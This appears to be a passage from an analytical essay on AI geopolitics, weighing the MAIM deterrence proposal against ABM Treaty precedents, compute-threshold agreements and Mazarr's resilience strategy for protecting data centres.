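States have agreed to stay vulnerable before. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles to two sites each, and later to one, deliberately leaving most of their cities exposed. With good missile defences, a country might have struck first, hoping to intercept whatever its weakened enemy fired back. An agreement not to harden data centres would apply the same idea to AI.

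The comparison with Cold War deterrence is partly valid. Data centres take the place of cities, and the means of sabotage that of missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union protected their missiles in submarines and hardened silos, and MAIM likewise allows a state to protect its missiles and hackers.

Exposed cities gave both sides in the Cold War a reason to leave each other alone, and an American president would have gained very little except revenge by destroying a Soviet one. Destroying a data centre, however, removes the thing the attacker fears, so exposed data centres give a frightened rival a reason to attack first. Mazarr's complaint that MAIM inverts the logic of nuclear deterrence is strongest on this point.

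The ABM Treaty was also easier to monitor than limits on AI projects' security would be. Missile defences needed large radars and launchers that had no civilian use and were visible to satellites. A company can greatly improve its computer security without changing anything visible from space, and it has ordinary commercial reasons to do so. It can also copy a model's weights to another country in seconds over a fast connection.

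The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted thirty years, far longer than MAIM's proponents need an agreement to last. The United States left it in 2002, saying that it had to defend itself against terrorists and smaller hostile states. An agreement on data centres might face the same pressure from the start, because Iranian drones and missiles have already hit several. Washington and Beijing would have to let each other defend against third parties without allowing defences that also worked against a great power.

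### Can a state threaten what it cannot see?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. David Abecassis of MIRI calls this circular. A state can't credibly threaten to attack a rival for crossing a red line unless it can detect the crossing, and it can't do that until it has the inspections.

The one solution Abecassis sees is to threaten AI projects that aren't dangerous, or targets unrelated to AI. He thinks this would be unprecedented and expects states to resist what amounts to blackmail. He also thinks any transparency a state extracted this way would need very close checking before anyone relied on it.

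Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can begin with espionage and limited sabotage, which each state can carry out on its own, and "mature into a system of international verification". They argue that states won't rush to accept inspection without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage provides one.

The earlier model of an attacker's decision suggests how this might start. In that model, one spy's alarm had a 27% chance of being genuine, which did not justify a missile campaign. A cyberattack with a 20% chance of causing enough delay has an expected benefit of only about 5 out of 100, but the harm from retaliation might well be smaller than that. A poorly informed state can therefore make small, credible threats, and it could use them to ask for small concessions, such as visits to a few declared sites.

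The answer to such a request is also evidence. Suppose a state that is hiding a recursion refuses 90% of the time, and an innocent one refuses 20% of the time. A refusal then raises the chance of a real recursion from 27% to about 62%. But if innocent states refuse 80% of the time, because they want to protect their secrets, a refusal raises it to only 29%. The Cold War looks more like the second case. The Soviet Union's objections to on-site inspection held up arms control agreements, but because everyone expected it to refuse, its refusals revealed very little.

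So the objection isn't fatal, because a state with some information can use it to get more. The proponents' main difficulty is time. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation*, the International Atomic Energy Agency got its model agreement on inspections only thirteen years after its founding. If superintelligence could arrive within a few years, states would have to move from espionage to inspection much faster than they did with nuclear technology.

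A related problem, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, is that MAIM can work only if the main governments already believe in it. A government that doesn't think its rival fears superintelligence will not expect an attack and may provoke one by accident. Hendrycks and Khoja think this unlikely, because many American national security analysts already know the arguments and Chinese analysts are presumably just as alert.

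### Moving the red line back to chips

Abecassis's proposed red line, at chip production or the concentration of compute, would avoid the circularity. A rival can watch factories and large building sites without anyone's permission, so the monitoring doesn't depend on a threat having already succeeded. Breakout would also take longer, because a country that crossed the line would still have to build or fill its data centres before it could train anything.

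The agreement that he later drafted with Scher and colleagues shows what this might involve in practice. The United States and China would lead a coalition with these rules:

- Members may not train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring.
- Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place, worth about $500,000 in 2025, must keep them in a monitored facility.
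- Members may not do research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

Sixteen of these chips would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the upper one. The ban on research exists partly because better methods keep reducing the compute that a dangerous model needs. Governments would rely on spies, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers to enforce the ban. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

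The proposal has serious drawbacks. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so a company could not legally train a model on that scale again. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars. But the world would forgo the benefits of more capable general AI, potentially for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, along with losses for industry and investors, the end of the American lead, and some risk that governments would abuse their new surveillance powers.

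These losses also make the line harder to defend. In the earlier model of a state deciding whether to race, restraint was worth 40 and sabotage had to eliminate the lead 69% of the time. If the stricter rules reduced the value of restraint to 25, sabotage would have to succeed about 88% of the time. Better monitoring might raise the success rate that much, since rivals would know where the chips were and have more time to act.

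The agreement still depends on coercion. Its members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other ways of disrupting a forbidden project. Abecassis therefore keeps MAIM's threat but applies it earlier, when the target is a growing stock of chips rather than a recursion with only weeks left to run. Scher and colleagues concede that, because the agreement lets existing chips survive, a country that openly broke the rules might be able to move quickly, leaving others little time to stop it. They also accept that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement, and propose building up to it in stages.

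### Making AI projects harder to attack

Mazarr would go in the opposite direction. His proposal, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts:

1. The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
2. The United States learns as much as it can about AI programmes in China and elsewhere.
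3. It keeps investing in AI so that it doesn't fall decisively behind.
4. It makes its AI infrastructure and the rest of society more resilient.

Mazarr considers the fourth part the most important. The government would disperse, conceal, harden and actively defend AI infrastructure, and would prepare the country to keep working through cyberattacks and other disasters. He wants an equivalent of the Cold War's secure nuclear arsenals, so that no attacker could expect to escape the consequences of an attack.

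Protecting AI projects discourages attacks, but it also removes the threat that MAIM relies on. In an earlier example, a government attacked because its expected benefit of 36 exceeded an expected loss of 30 from retaliation. If dispersal and hardening halve the attack's chance of success, the expected benefit falls to 18 and the government holds back. The state that wants to race can do the same calculation. Once it no longer fears sabotage, it races whenever it values winning above restraint, as it does in the threshold model, where winning was worth 100 and restraint 40.

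Mazarr can accept this because he expects gradual progress, which would reduce the advantage of arriving first and make a race less dangerous. But his plan is in tension with itself, because the United States would conceal parts of its AI infrastructure while trying to learn everything about China's. If China did the same, each would know less about the other. A promise not to attack is also nearly impossible to verify, since a government can make one and still keep its plans and weapons. Mazarr admits that promises alone would not be enough, because the two countries trust each other too little.

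Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy combines resilience with new ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. If a country can counter whatever its rival's AI invents, coming second is less disastrous and coming first is worth less. To make racing unattractive without any threat of sabotage, such defences would have to reduce the value of winning from 100 to below 40. Frelinger and Mueller don't promise so large a reduction. They present Rideout as a way to avoid disaster on the path to AGI, not as a plan to win the race or slow it.

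Another advantage of resilience is that a country can start building it without its rival's consent. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) already recommends building more data centres to provide redundancy, setting federal standards for their physical and computer security, and designating them as critical infrastructure. A government that followed this advice would make MAIM harder to maintain, even if it had never considered MAIM.

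### An opaque, hardened race

Hendrycks and Khoja expect a secretive, heavily hardened race to lead to "panic and uncontrolled escalation". Each government would treat the race as a national emergency, knowing little about its rival's progress and having no limited way to slow it down. A government that feared imminent defeat would have to either accept defeat or start a much larger war, whereas under MAIM it would have had milder options.

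Whether this would happen depends largely on whether a small lead can suddenly become overwhelming. If it can't, governments would have time to see what a rival's AI could do and adapt, and Mazarr's approach looks considerably safer than a standing threat to bomb data centres. If a recursion could produce dominance within months, resilience would protect the leader's project during those months, and the country that was behind could still lose even if it withstood every cyberattack.

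Chips that an enemy can't find or destroy may also be harder for an international authority to shut down if a project loses control of its AI. But keeping projects vulnerable wouldn't remove the danger of losing control. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that even if the United States and China stopped fearing each other, they might still rush towards superintelligence for economic reasons and build something they couldn't control.

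A state could protect its data centres from missiles without keeping their work secret, by letting inspectors see what the chips were doing. Its rival would get fewer false alarms, and neither side would need to keep weapons ready for a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja would probably object that a state safe from sabotage has little reason to let inspectors in, and that its rival could do little about any violation they found. A government might still admit inspectors to calm a frightened rival, but it could shut them out when it began a recursion.
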